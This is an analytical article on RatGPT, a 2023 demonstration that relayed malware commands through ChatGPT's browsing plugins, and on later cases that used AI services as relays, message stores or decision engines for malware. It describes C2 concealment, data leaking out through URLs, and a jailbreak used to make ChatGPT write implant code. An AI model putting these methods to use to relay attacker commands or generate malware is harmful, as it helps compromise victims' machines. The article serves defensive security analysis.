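# RatGPT: using web-browsing chat models to relay malware commands

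## How malware hides its communications, and what chat models with web access added

*RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) describes a proof of concept in which malware on a victim's computer received commands through ChatGPT. The attacker put the commands on a web page they controlled, and the malware repeatedly sent ChatGPT requests to look up that page. ChatGPT opened the page and returned its text, and the malware extracted the commands and ran them. The victim's computer and the attacker's server never connected directly. The name plays on "remote access trojan" (RAT), a malicious program that passes for harmless software and lets an attacker control the computer remotely.

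RatGPT combined two things that already existed. Attackers had been sending malware traffic through popular web services for more than a decade, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to open web pages a few months earlier.

### Command and control

Attackers usually need a way to communicate with their malware once it is on a machine. They use a command and control (C2) channel to send orders to the malicious program, called an implant, and receive the results. An implant that only steals saved passwords has to send out one bundle of data and may never need an order. A remote access trojan (RAT) needs traffic in both directions for as long as the attacker wants to keep working, because the attacker reads each result before choosing the next command.

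The implant normally opens the connection, because corporate firewalls tend to block unsolicited connections from the internet but let machines inside the network reach ordinary websites. It polls a server at intervals to collect any waiting commands and send back the output of earlier ones.

Defenders look for that contact, and the address is the quickest thing to check. An intrusion detection system (IDS), software that watches network traffic for signs of attack, can compare each destination with lists of IP addresses and domains from earlier attacks. *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, also names non-standard ports and obscure or custom protocols as common indicators. An analyst who has reverse-engineered a malware family can write a signature, a more specific rule that matches the pattern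 of its messages, and the IDS then flags those messages even when the address is new.

Timing can also give an implant away. A program that polls every minute through the night produces regular traffic, unlike a person reading websites. Mail clients and update checkers also poll regularly, so regularity alone is weak evidence of malware. Beckerich and colleagues had the RatGPT program poll at a fixed interval, so its traffic was regular too.

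The address is the most dangerous of these clues for the attacker, because anyone who uses it to block or seize the server may cut off every implant that depends on that server.

### Hiding behind services that everyone uses

Attackers can get round the problem by using a server that nobody wants to block. The standard description of this technique is *Web Service* (2017), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It defines the technique as using an existing, legitimate external web service to relay data to or from a compromised system. According to the entry, machines on the victim's network were probably in contact with Google or Microsoft before the infection, so a little more traffic to the same place hardly stands out. It adds that the providers routinely encrypt their connections, which hides the content from anyone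 watching the network, and that an analyst who dissects the implant may find only the address of a public service, while the attacker's own server stays hidden and can be moved.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), a companion entry on two-way channels, lists dozens of cases. The espionage tool ComRAT could receive commands and send out information through Gmail's ordinary web interface. Crutch used Dropbox for the same purpose, and OilCheck read draft messages in a shared Outlook account. Attackers still use such services. Those behind the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland (a wiper is malware that destroys data) communicated with both Dropbox and Pastebin. Recorded Future reports that the hacking group BlueBravo used Notion, a note-taking and project-management service, for C2 before moving to Microsoft OneDrive.

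Only some of this abuse is what Recorded Future calls full C2, where the service carries all communication between the attacker and the implant, so the two never connect directly. In "dead drop resolving", the implant only reads the current address of the attacker's real server from the service, for example from a social-media profile, and then connects to that server directly. Other malware uses the services just to download further components or upload stolen files. RatGPT is closest to full C2.

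This distinction affects any estimate of how common the practice is. Recorded Future examined more than 400 malware families, using data from 2021 and 2022, and found that 25% abused a legitimate service in some way. Of those, 29% used it for full C2, or about 7% of all the families. Among the 106 families of RATs and other backdoors, 15% abused a service, and 38% of those used it for full C2, or about six families. The sample excludes ransomware and cryptocurrency miners. It also leans towards malware that the company's systems already detected, so it probably undercounts implants that hide well.

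In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues counted individual samples instead of families. They drew 3,000 Windows malware samples at random from VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, taking 1,000 for each year from 2020 to 2022. Their analysis tool traced what each program did with the data it fetched, so a program that only opened a popular site to test its internet connection did not count. They found that 367 samples (12.2%) relied on web applications and on no server of the attacker's own. The number rose from 53 in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022. Only 22 of the 367 fetched messages, such as commands, for the malware's internal use, while 120 fetched another program and ran it. At least among malware that has been caught, abuse of legitimate services is common, but only a minority of samples run a whole C2 channel through one.

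This cover makes the attacker dependent on the provider. Dropbox, for example, can close the attacker's account. If the implant identifies itself with an API key, a credential that lets a program use a service, the provider can revoke the key. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) gives this as the usual drawback of C2 through Gmail, Dropbox or Notion. The victim can also cut off the channel, since a company whose staff never use Notion can simply block it.

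A provider can take down the content that malware relies on, but it may not act for a long time because somebody has to find and report the abuse first. Yao and colleagues measured the delay between the day an attacker created content on a web service and the day the matching malware first reached VirusTotal. It averaged 253 days overall, 59 days for content on Google Drive and 583 for content on GitHub. When the researchers sent their evidence to the providers, the providers took down half of the content that was still live. The researchers were still waiting for answers about the rest when they wrote.

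Defenders inside the victim's network still have one good clue, the program that opens the connection. MITRE ATT&CK's detection advice focuses on uncommon processes that contact web services, especially those that send out a lot of data or connect repeatedly. For example, a browser connecting to Dropbox is normal on most office machines, but a scripting engine doing so at three in the morning is worth investigating. A company can also decrypt and inspect traffic at a proxy, though Recorded Future warns that this creates privacy and compliance problems.

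### ChatGPT's access to the web in 2023

At the start of 2023, ChatGPT could not have relayed commands to malware, because it could only produce text from what it had learned in training. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on March 23 the company began letting users and developers from a waitlist try plugins, which were add-ons that let the model call outside services. OpenAI hosted two, a web browser and a tool for running code, and companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram built others.

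In its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI explained that its own browser could make only GET requests, which ask a server for a page, and could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The remaining risk matters for C2 because a server that receives a GET request learns the exact address the visitor asked for, so even a read-only browser sends out a little information. The company's testers had also found that plugins without safeguards could bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received.

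The developer of a third-party plugin put a service online and wrote a description of it. The model read the description and called the service during a conversation when it seemed useful. A plugin that opened web pages therefore fetched them through its developer's service rather than through OpenAI's built-in browser, which could only make GET requests.

OpenAI began offering browsing and plugins to paying subscribers in beta on May 12, along with a Plugin Store for installing third-party add-ons. On July 3 it disabled the built-in browser because users who asked for the full text of a web page could sometimes get it, which OpenAI did not want. Beckerich and colleagues had planned to use that browser for RatGPT, so they switched to third-party plugins. Few plugins could browse the web at large, but there were enough for the project.

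Built-in browsing returned for subscribers on September 27 and left beta on October 17. On November 6 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build from instructions, extra knowledge and built-in skills. OpenAI then phased out plugins. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, users could no longer start plugin conversations from March 19, 2024, and existing ones ended on April 9.

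By October 2026, OpenAI's notes use "plugins" to mean connected apps such as iCloud Mail and Calendar, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* direct some business customers to a "Plugin Creator" in place of custom GPTs. The plugin store that RatGPT depended on is gone. RatGPT exploited a chat model's ability to open a web address and report what is there (web fetch, for short), and that ability is now built into ChatGPT itself.

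When an implant uses Dropbox or Gmail for C2, the attacker's messages sit in an account on that service. A chat model with web fetch can instead retrieve them from the attacker's own website, so the AI service acts as a relay between the implant and the attacker's server, which never connect directly. The only traffic visible on the victim's network is to the AI company. The attacker's address appears in the prompt and in the request that the AI service or its plugin sends out, where the victim's IDS can't detect it. Beckerich and colleagues considered this good cover because they judged that defenders widely treated connections to a language model as legitimate.

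### A deceived user and a malicious one

Researchers had already found a different but serious security problem in chat models that read web pages. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named it indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content that a model is likely to read, hoping the model will follow them against its user's interest. RatGPT instead uses the model to relay commands to malware.

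The attack works because a language model receives the user's question and the contents of a web page in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions. If an attacker plants a sentence on a web page telling the model to recommend a fraudulent site, that sentence may influence the answer when a user asks for a summary and the model retrieves the page. Greshake and colleagues showed attacks of this sort on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, and on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In the Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, even text invisible to the user affected the model.

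The possible harms they describe range from false summaries to theft of personal data. In one case, a compromised model fetches new instructions from the attacker's server, which looks a lot like C2. But the attacker in that case controls the model or the application around it. Beckerich and colleagues point out that the communication seems to stay inside the AI system and not reach the user's own computer.

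In indirect prompt injection, an honest user's chat model reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions. In RatGPT, the attacker also writes the page, but malware sends the prompts, and it is designed to retrieve what the attacker wrote. The human victim sends no prompts and may not know that ChatGPT is involved.

Defences against indirect prompt injection don't stop this kind of relay. They try to make the model follow its user and ignore instructions in web pages, but here the attacker controls both the request and the page. A model that treats the page strictly as data and accurately reports its contents has done everything the implant needs. The implant doesn't have to trick the model into fetching the page either, because the browsing feature is meant to open and describe pages. To stop the relay, a defender has to detect that the request comes from a malicious program or that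 the page belongs to an attacker, and a single request may show neither.

The technique lets an attacker communicate with a compromised machine, but it doesn't get malware onto the machine in the first place. The RatGPT scenario begins when a person runs a program that looks harmless, and Check Point Research's later version starts from a computer that the attacker has already infected. Beckerich and colleagues write of using ChatGPT for the "dissemination of malicious software", but ChatGPT supplied code for a program that the victim had already started. The ordinary measures that keep people from running untrusted software would stop the attack before the program sent its first prompt.

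## The 2023 RatGPT experiment

Mika Beckerich, Laura Plein and Sergio Coronado built RatGPT at Luxembourg Tech School, a non-profit association. They posted the first version of their paper to the preprint server arXiv on August 17, 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI had switched off the browser they had planned to use. A revised version with the same experiment and claims followed. They wanted only to show that the relay could work, and left a powerful implementation outside the study's scope.

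### How a message travelled

The researchers called a plugin "vulnerable" if it could browse the web and would open any address the user named. The word is odd here, because a plugin that summarises web pages must do both to work as intended. Hines (2023), in *OpenAI Increases GPT-4 Message Cap To 50 For ChatGPT Plus Users*, counted at least 700 plugins on offer in July 2023, but most of them connected ChatGPT to a single service instead.

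On the attacker's side, a virtual private server with a public address hosted the web page for commands. The implant, a Python program on the victim's machine, contained prepared prompts, access tokens for ChatGPT, the plugins' identifiers and a little code for cleaning up the model's answers. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 with a browsing plugin, connected the two. The researchers also paid for an outside service that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

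For example, an attacker who wants a list of files writes the command on the web page. At its next poll, the implant prompts ChatGPT for what is new on that page. ChatGPT calls the plugin, and the plugin's service requests the page from the attacker's server. The plugin returns the text to the model, which includes it in an answer. The implant extracts the command from the answer and runs it.

The implant sends the file list back the same way, by asking ChatGPT to open another address on the attacker's server. This time the address contains the list, so the server receives the data with the request even though no page exists there.

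The plugins that Beckerich and colleagues used processed the pages they opened, for example by summarising them or extracting keywords. Changing one word, which would hardly matter in a news summary, could make a command do nothing or do the wrong thing. The researchers give little attention to this weakness and report no figures for how often a command arrived intact.

### The staged test

The infection was hypothetical. Beckerich and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise the program as a free way to use ChatGPT's paid version, but they did not try this on anyone, and they describe the result as access to a machine in "a theoretical network". When opened, the program seemed to fail, but it kept running in the background after its window was closed.

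The researchers, then acting as the attacker, first sent a single command to find out which user was logged in, which folder the program was running in, and what files that folder held. They combined the three questions because each separate reply would have used up another of the limited number of messages. The reply listed a text file of passwords, which they had planted for the demonstration. Their second command read the file, and its contents reached the server.

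The whole loop worked. The channel delivered a command and returned its output to a person, who read it and chose the next command. This is good evidence that such a channel was possible in mid-2023. The planted file makes the theft look easier than it would be on a real machine, but that hardly affects the result, since the channel would have carried any other short text as well. A large file would have needed many messages because web addresses have practical length limits, and the researchers did not report trying to send one.

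### Writing the code and carrying the messages

RatGPT used ChatGPT to write part of the implant and to relay the implant's messages. These are separate ideas, and generating implant code was much more fragile than relaying messages.

When the program first ran, it had no functions for executing the attacker's commands or for uploading and downloading files. It prompted ChatGPT to write them, then ran the returned code directly in memory. This helps an attacker because a scanner examining the file on disk finds prompts instead of malicious code. ChatGPT's safeguards blocked requests like these, so the researchers adapted a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules.

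Even with the jailbreak, the generated code was unreliable. Most often it lacked some of the functions it needed, or the part that interpreted commands had errors. As a result, some implants did not respond to commands, and others recognised a command but had no code to run for it. Beckerich and colleagues write that they could not guarantee a working result, but they don't report how many attempts failed.

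The researchers had similar trouble with the server's address. To keep it out of the file, they had the program assemble it from ChatGPT's answers to four questions. One wrong number would have pointed the program at a stranger's server and could have sent the victim's data there. They first asked for the tenth Fibonacci number, expecting 34, but over several attempts ChatGPT returned 47, 38, 39 and 21. Questions about historical facts gave stable answers, so they used those instead.

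These failures date from 2023. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer to see whether malware could carry its own model. In the best set-up, one model always produced a working Python backdoor within five attempts. The researchers still consider these models too demanding for widespread use in malware. Even so, attackers may soon be able to generate code on a victim's machine without ChatGPT, although anyone who wants to control the implant remotely will still need some channel.

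The relay requires much less of the model, because reading a web page is ordinary use. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to prevent it. The page may contain a line of computer commands, but so do many programming tutorials. In principle, an implant that already contained its own functions could use the relay without a jailbreak. Beckerich and colleagues did not test that version, because their program always combined the two ideas.

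### The message budget

OpenAI limited how many messages a subscriber could send to GPT-4 in three hours, and the implant used six before it received its first command. One message generated the code, four produced the server's address and one reported to the server that the implant was running. After that, every poll used a message, even when no command was waiting, and every reply used another. The staged theft, with its two commands, therefore took at least ten messages.

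Beckerich and colleagues don't state the message cap, which was changing as they worked. Hines reported in July that it had risen from 25 to 50 messages, plugins included, though some subscribers still saw the old limit and others said they could send up to 200. In a July 19 post reproduced by Search Engine Journal (2023), OpenAI also gave the limit as 50 and promised it to everyone within about a week. The entry for that day in OpenAI's release notes now lists a limit of 40.

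The GPT-4 usage cap in August 2023 was more likely 50 than 40, because the release notes still describe the change as doubling the earlier cap of 25. The figure of 40 may come from a later edit. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4* gives a cap of 40 and mentions GPTs, which OpenAI didn't introduce until November 2023.

The paper doesn't give the polling interval either. The table shows how many messages an implant would have had left for replies in its first three hours, after using six to start up.

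| Polling interval | Polls in three hours | Left under a cap of 25 | Left under a cap of 40 | Left under a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36 | none | none | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 18 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 15 minutes | 12 | 7 | 22 | 32 |

With a cap of 50 and a poll every five minutes, the attacker could receive eight replies in the first three hours. That is enough to look around a machine and take a small file, but it would be painfully slow for anyone used to seeing results at once. With a cap of 40, the implant would use up its allowance before the three hours were over without sending anything back. Polling less often saves messages but delays each command. After the first three hours, the start-up messages no longer count toward the cap, which leaves slightly more for replies. However, the generated code exists only in memory, so the implant would have to use messages to generate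 it again if the computer restarted.

The message limit applied to the account, and the program contained the account's tokens, so all copies of the same file would have shared one allowance. Nine copies launched together would have needed 54 messages just to start. A large campaign would have required many paid accounts, each of which OpenAI could close.

None of this was meant as a defence against malware. According to the forum reply, the caps were mainly due to a shortage of computing power, and the hope was to lift them. On August 28, eleven days after the first version of the RatGPT paper, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise with unlimited access to GPT-4.

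### CAPTCHAs and disappearing plugins

The implant used the connection behind the ChatGPT website, where plugins were available, instead of the paid interface that OpenAI offers to software developers. A cloud security company guarded the website connection against bots, and the implant often triggered the company's challenges. The outside solving service got past them several times, but Beckerich and colleagues found this harder as the work went on.

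"RatGPT" doesn't specify which machine contacted the CAPTCHA-solving service. If it was the victim's, its network traffic would have included connections to a service that few offices have any reason to use. That would have reduced the advantage of hiding the malware's traffic behind ChatGPT.

The plugins were unreliable too. The one the researchers had chosen sometimes vanished from the store or could no longer reach their server, which broke the channel until they found a replacement. They recommend enabling several plugins as a fallback but do not name the ones they used, so readers cannot tell how many worked or for how long.

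An experiment in *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) partly fills that gap. In it, a web page caused ChatGPT to leak a user's conversation. The researchers used a browsing plugin called WebPilot to open the page and a second plugin to save the conversation as a document. The link to that document then reached the attacker's server inside an ordinary request for a web page. The attack worked with each of the eight most popular plugins for reading web pages. This supports the part of RatGPT that might seem least plausible, that popular plugins would deliver data to a server the attacker chooses. It doesn't reproduce RatGPT, because the victim here is a deceived user.

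### What the researchers claimed about detection

Beckerich and colleagues write that they could simulate the attack without an intrusion detection system (IDS) noticing it. They argue that traffic to a language model looks legitimate, which was a sensible argument for many networks in 2023. But they report no test against an IDS and give no product name, settings or logs, so the experiment can't settle whether one would have noticed the attack. An IDS that checked only addresses would probably have missed RatGPT, but one that flagged an unfamiliar Python program contacting ChatGPT at regular intervals might have caught it.

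The paper likewise reports no antivirus scans to support its claim that the method bypasses "many malware scanners". Some success is plausible, since the file contained no finished malicious functions for a scanner to recognise. But the researchers concede that a human analyst could quickly work out what the program did, because its prompts were in plain language and only thinly disguised. They also propose that future scanners look for prompts inside programs, which would make RatGPT detectable by its most unusual feature.

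The researchers also claim that the attack leaves no traces on the victim's machine that point directly to the attacker. This is true in a narrow sense, because the two machines never connect and the generated code stays in memory. But the program file contains access tokens for a particular ChatGPT account, which OpenAI could look up. It also contains the questions used to get the server's address from ChatGPT. The researchers chose questions that ChatGPT answered the same way every time, so an analyst who asked them again could expect to get the same address.

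OpenAI would have had an even fuller record, because every command and every stolen file passed through the account as conversation text. According to its release notes from May 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for 30 days even when a user had turned off chat history. RatGPT hid the attacker from the victim's network, but its secrecy depended on nobody asking OpenAI to check those conversations.

The paper makes its strongest claim in its conclusion, which refers to "efficient and undetected attacks around the world". The experiment behind it was a demonstration on a machine the researchers controlled. The channel needed regular repair, and the paper reports no success rate.

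### How later research describes RatGPT

Several later papers describe the experiment accurately, usually in a sentence or two. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024) presents ChatGPT as a proxy between victim and attacker, and Hortea and colleagues call RatGPT a proof of concept for using a GPT model as a C2 channel.

Other papers misclassify RatGPT. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) lists it among specialised offensive AI models, beside WormGPT and FraudGPT, which are chatbots built for criminals, but RatGPT is not a model. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes the covert channel correctly in its text, but a table classes RatGPT as an AI agent for exploiting software vulnerabilities. RatGPT exploited no vulnerabilities, and a person chose every command. The RatGPT paper's references to "vulnerable" plugins may have caused the confusion. *CogniCrypt* (Edward and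 Eslamimehr, 2026) credits RatGPT with demonstrating automated phishing and the generation of C2 infrastructure. The RatGPT researchers only suggested a lure, and they set up the server themselves.

RatGPT sent its traffic through the connection behind the ChatGPT website, which Beckerich and colleagues call a "Web API". Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) write in *Living Off the LLM* that RatGPT hides its traffic in seemingly legitimate API calls, which could be mistaken for calls to OpenAI's developer interface. The distinction matters to a defender because a company that blocked the developer interface but left the website open for its staff would not have stopped RatGPT.

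The paper's publication status is unclear. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) cites it as an article in volume 37 of the *ACM/IMS Journal of Data Science*. The header of the revised version lists that journal and volume, but also a publication year of 2018 and a row of Xs in place of the document identifier. These details look like sample values left over from a publisher's template.

The survey by Nourmohammadzadeh Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues, in *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, mistakenly gives the model as GPT-2 in its text, though its table correctly lists GPT-4. An earlier version, *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), contains the same error and also dates RatGPT to 2022, before ChatGPT had plugins.

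A more serious error concerns detection. The RatGPT paper reports no test of a security product, but Nourmohammadzadeh Motlagh and colleagues cite it to explain why several antivirus products in a separate study failed to detect programs written by language models. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* also describes the RatGPT malware as "remaining undetected".

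## Later demonstrations and malware that used AI services

In February 2026, Check Point Research demonstrated RatGPT's closest successor, using xAI's Grok and Microsoft Copilot as relays. Attackers had already run command and control through an OpenAI service in a real intrusion, but that channel needed neither web browsing nor a model.

### Grok and Copilot as relays

Check Point Research looked for AI services that answered without a login, so that the implant would need neither an account nor an API key. The service also had to open a web page the researchers chose, pass data to that page in the URL, and include the page's contents in its answer. Grok and Copilot did all of this through their ordinary websites.

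The researchers registered a domain and put up a decoy fan site for Siamese cats, which they generated with an AI model. One page compared breeds. When a request for that page carried data, the comparison included an extra column containing a Windows command. Anyone who opened the page without sending data, such as a moderator following up a complaint, would have seen only the breed comparison.

The researchers first tried the exchange by hand in a browser without logging in, and both Grok and Copilot returned the planted command. They then wrote a Windows program to automate it. The program collected basic information about the machine, added it to the address of the cat page, and opened one of the assistants in a hidden browser window. The assistant fetched and summarised the page, and the program extracted the command from the answer and ran it. In the test, the command opened the Windows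 calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an outsider can start programs on a machine.

Check Point's program did away with most of what had made RatGPT awkward, including the paid account, the third-party plugin and the jailbreak. It already contained the code for running commands, so it only needed the assistant to read a web page. Beckerich and colleagues never tested that version of the relay. Check Point showed that it works even if the model refuses to write malware.

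Both services blocked bare IP addresses and unencrypted pages, so the researchers needed a domain name and an HTTPS site. This helps defenders a little, because a registrar can suspend a domain. Content checks stopped some obvious transfers of sensitive data but not disguised ones.

Check Point Research does not report how many messages an anonymous visitor could send before the service slowed down or blocked them, so the demonstration gives little indication of how much data the channel could carry. The researchers describe the program as intentionally simple. They expect that an attacker could easily add features such as scheduled check-ins and further downloads, but they did not build them. They also report no test against an IDS. Their claim that the traffic blends in rests on the same reasoning as in the RatGPT paper. That reasoning is more persuasive now that so many offices use AI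 assistants every day, but neither team measured how well the traffic blends in.

The researchers reported their findings to the security teams at Microsoft and xAI. According to Check Point, Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Check Point doesn't describe the change or mention any reply or fix from xAI. When it announced the work, it had not seen attackers use the technique in active campaigns. It also warned that any AI service that can open web pages could be abused this way, so the change to Copilot doesn't protect other services.

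### SesameOp and the OpenAI account used as a letterbox

In July 2025, about seven months before the Check Point demonstration, Microsoft incident responders found malware in a victim's network. The malware, which Microsoft named SesameOp, used OpenAI for C2. The attackers had been in the network for several months, and Microsoft concluded that they wanted long-term access for espionage. Microsoft did not identify the victim or the group responsible.

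SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants and store messages and settings for them. The attackers used only the storage. They left an encrypted command as a message in an OpenAI account. The implant held a key to the same account and checked a list there to see whether a command was waiting. If so, it fetched the command, deleted the stored copy, then decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine. It encrypted the output, stored it as a new message and added an entry to the list to tell the attackers that a result was ready. The entries included the infected machine's name, so the attackers could control several machines through one account.

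SesameOp's command channel did not use a model. The program's internal name includes "OpenAIAgent", but Microsoft found that it used none of OpenAI's agent tools. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reviewed the account and found that it had made only limited API calls. SesameOp is therefore more like OilCheck, which used a shared Outlook account, than like RatGPT. An attacker could run the same scheme on almost any service that stores text.

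SesameOp's channel was more dependable than RatGPT's because it left out the model. RatGPT's plugins could garble a command, but a message store returns text unchanged, which also makes it easy to send encrypted text. OpenAI could have read RatGPT's conversations in its records, but it would have needed the keys to read SesameOp's messages. Safety training had no effect on SesameOp because no model received a prompt.

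The implant's weak point was the API key it contained, which an investigator who found the implant could report. Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. This cut off the command channel, but the attackers had already spent months in the network. Microsoft doesn't say how much of that time they were using SesameOp.

The responders first found web shells, small programs that run an attacker's commands on a web server. The web shells received their commands from malicious processes hidden inside Microsoft Visual Studio utilities. The responders then looked for other Visual Studio utilities that were loading unusual libraries and found SesameOp. They did not find it through its traffic to OpenAI. The case is better evidence than either laboratory relay that C2 through an AI company can go unnoticed in a working network.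 The evidence would be stronger if Microsoft had described the victim's network monitoring.

When Microsoft published its analysis, OpenAI was due to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. Retiring it removes one place where malware can exchange messages, but AI companies have since added other places to store text. In November 2026 the security company Darktrace demonstrated a covert C2 channel through the shared memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Darktrace's *Living off the AI* takes its title from "living off the land", which means attacking a network with tools already installed there.

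*Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a lab demonstration in which researchers, starting with stolen API keys, controlled Claude Code through its memory stores and extracted a 1 GB file through Anthropic's API. The file was far larger than RatGPT could have fitted into web addresses.

Unlike SesameOp, this channel uses a model. Claude Code reads the stored instructions and acts on them, so the implant is replaced by an agent that the company may have installed itself. A defender who looks for unfamiliar programs contacting an AI service would see a familiar one. But the attacker must first obtain a key, which Anthropic or the key's owner can revoke. Darktrace tested the technique only in its own lab and presents it as something attackers could do.

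### Models that choose the next step

RatGPT, the Check Point relay and SesameOp all relayed commands that a person had written. Other malware uses a model to supply or select its next action. An early example was LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team linked to a phishing campaign in July 2025. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), the malware got its commands from an open Qwen model hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face.

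Such malware is still uncommon. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, reviewed the field about a year after LAMEHUG and found roughly nine named families that used AI, some of them research demonstrations. TechSpot reports that he then found about 20 more samples with the help of a new tracking tool. In February 2026 Check Point Research judged that AI-driven malware was largely experimental and often did nothing that ordinary decision rules couldn't do. It expected AI to help attackers mainly by choosing targets. For example, ransomware that encrypted only the most valuable files might finish before it set off an alarm that counts encrypted files.

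The most ambitious design so far is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals login details and cryptocurrency wallets, described in *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026). Once running, it queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) about what to do next. Each model's answer counts as a vote for one of a limited set of actions, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. It needs no further commands from a person, and the attacker doesn't have to run a command server.

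Fetterman calls this fully autonomous C2. The term fits only loosely, because the AI services carry no orders from the attacker, who made the important decisions in advance by writing the list of actions from which the models choose. The attacker still needs a way to receive stolen data, but the design removes the command server that defenders would normally try to block or seize. The program can also continue if one of the four services becomes unavailable.

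Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. Its researchers worked out the voting system from the program's code. The public version contained placeholder API keys and a dummy address for sending data, so they never saw the whole system run or how well four chatbots would carry out a theft. Development versions show that the author could insert working keys when building the program. Traces in the file led Talos to posts on forums for payment-card fraud, some from 2025, which suggests that the developer is a criminal rather than a researcher.

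The botnet kit x47.c, software for controlling many infected machines at once, also uses an AI service to make decisions, though the evidence for this comes mainly from its seller. Mascellino (2026), in *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*, summarises an analysis of the kit by Qrator Research Labs. An August advertisement offered it for $200 to $950, with the AI module only in the top package. The module has Grok assess an infected machine and choose among preset ways to stay installed and hidden. If Grok doesn't respond, the malware uses local rules instead.

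That fallback suggests the model is more a selling point than a necessity. Qrator worked from the advertisement, technical documents, screenshots and messages from the seller, and Mascellino mentions no infected machines. The kit also has a command that uses someone else's API key to run up their AI bill, but in that attack the AI service is the target and plays no part in C2.

There is better evidence that NIK C2 has been used, though its model does not relay commands or choose actions. In another Talos analysis, *NIK C2*, Raghuprasad (2026) reports that researchers found samples of the implant and an active server in the wild. They assessed with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was a fully functional framework, not just a proof of concept. An active server suggests that somebody is operating the malware, but does not by itself show that a particular victim was infected.

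The implant takes its orders from an ordinary C2 server. The operator can write a prompt, such as a request to analyse stolen data, and the implant sends it to OpenAI from the victim's computer and returns the answer. Blocking access to OpenAI would stop these queries but leave the attacker in control of the machine through the C2 server.

The framework also shows why an attacker might still prefer a private server, which is faster than a chatbot relay but offers less cover. Raghuprasad reports that when the implant's main connection fails, it polls its server every 250 milliseconds, or 43,200 times in three hours. RatGPT's account was probably limited to 50 messages, including replies, in the same period.

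Mascellino (2026) explains in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that the implant can use an OpenAI key already configured on the infected machine, so the operator doesn't have to supply one. OpenAI then bills the victim, and its logs attribute the requests to the victim's key. OpenAI closed the SesameOp account because it belonged to the attacker, but in this case the account belongs to the victim. The victim can replace the key, which stops the AI queries but not the rest of the malware.

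### Malware that only imitates AI traffic

Akamai, a cloud and security company, found a RAT whose traffic resembles requests to an AI service but involves no AI company. The attackers' C2 server runs on Tencent Cloud, and its web address copies the format that OpenAI and many other providers use for chat requests. An administrator skimming a log might mistake the traffic for an application calling a model. Akamai says the server could in theory run a model, but it found that the address was there for camouflage.

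Akamai's summary describes the malware as trying to hide behind a legitimate AI interface, which is easy to misread. The attackers control the server, and a defender who checks the address can see that it is not an AI company's domain. The malware's requests also bear little resemblance to normal chat requests, which name a model, include a list of messages and carry an authorisation key. The malware's requests had none of these. Akamai examined 151 chat interfaces in its customers' traffic and found that all of them broadly followed the usual format.

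The disguise hides a capable RAT that can run commands, take screenshots and create administrator accounts. Akamai found older variants from May and September 2025, so somebody had been developing the malware for months, but Akamai describes no particular victim. The developer seems to have shared the RatGPT researchers' view that traffic to a language model looks legitimate.

### Relay, message store and decision service compared

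How a defender can disrupt the malware depends on which of the three roles the AI service plays. A relay needs both the service's web fetch and the attacker's website, so blocking either one breaks it. With a message store, the attacker and the implant exchange messages through an account, which the provider can close. A decision service makes some of the attacker's decisions, but if it is blocked, the malware may fall back on other models or built-in rules. The last column of the table does not count a sample, an advertisement or an active server as a confirmed attack.

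| Case | Role of the AI service | Does a model run? | Credentials needed | Who can shut it off | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RatGPT | Relay | Yes | Paid ChatGPT account | OpenAI, the plugin's developer or the host of the attacker's page | No, demonstration |
| Check Point Research | Relay | Yes | None | Microsoft or xAI for its own assistant; the registrar for the attacker's domain | No, demonstration; Check Point had seen no criminal use when it announced the work |
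| SesameOp | Message store | No | OpenAI API key | OpenAI, which disabled the key and account | Yes, found in July 2025 |
| Darktrace | Message store, with Claude Code acting as the implant | Yes | Stolen Claude API key | Anthropic or the key's owner | No, lab test |
| LAMEHUG | Decision service | Yes | Access to Hugging Face's API | Hugging Face | Yes, linked to a phishing campaign in July 2025 |
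| CLOSEDQUORUM | Decision service | Yes, up to four | API keys for the models | The model providers, but all those in use would have to act | Not confirmed |
| x47.c | Decision service for staying installed and hidden | Yes, with local rules as a fallback | Access to Grok | xAI, for the AI module only | Not confirmed; advertised for sale |
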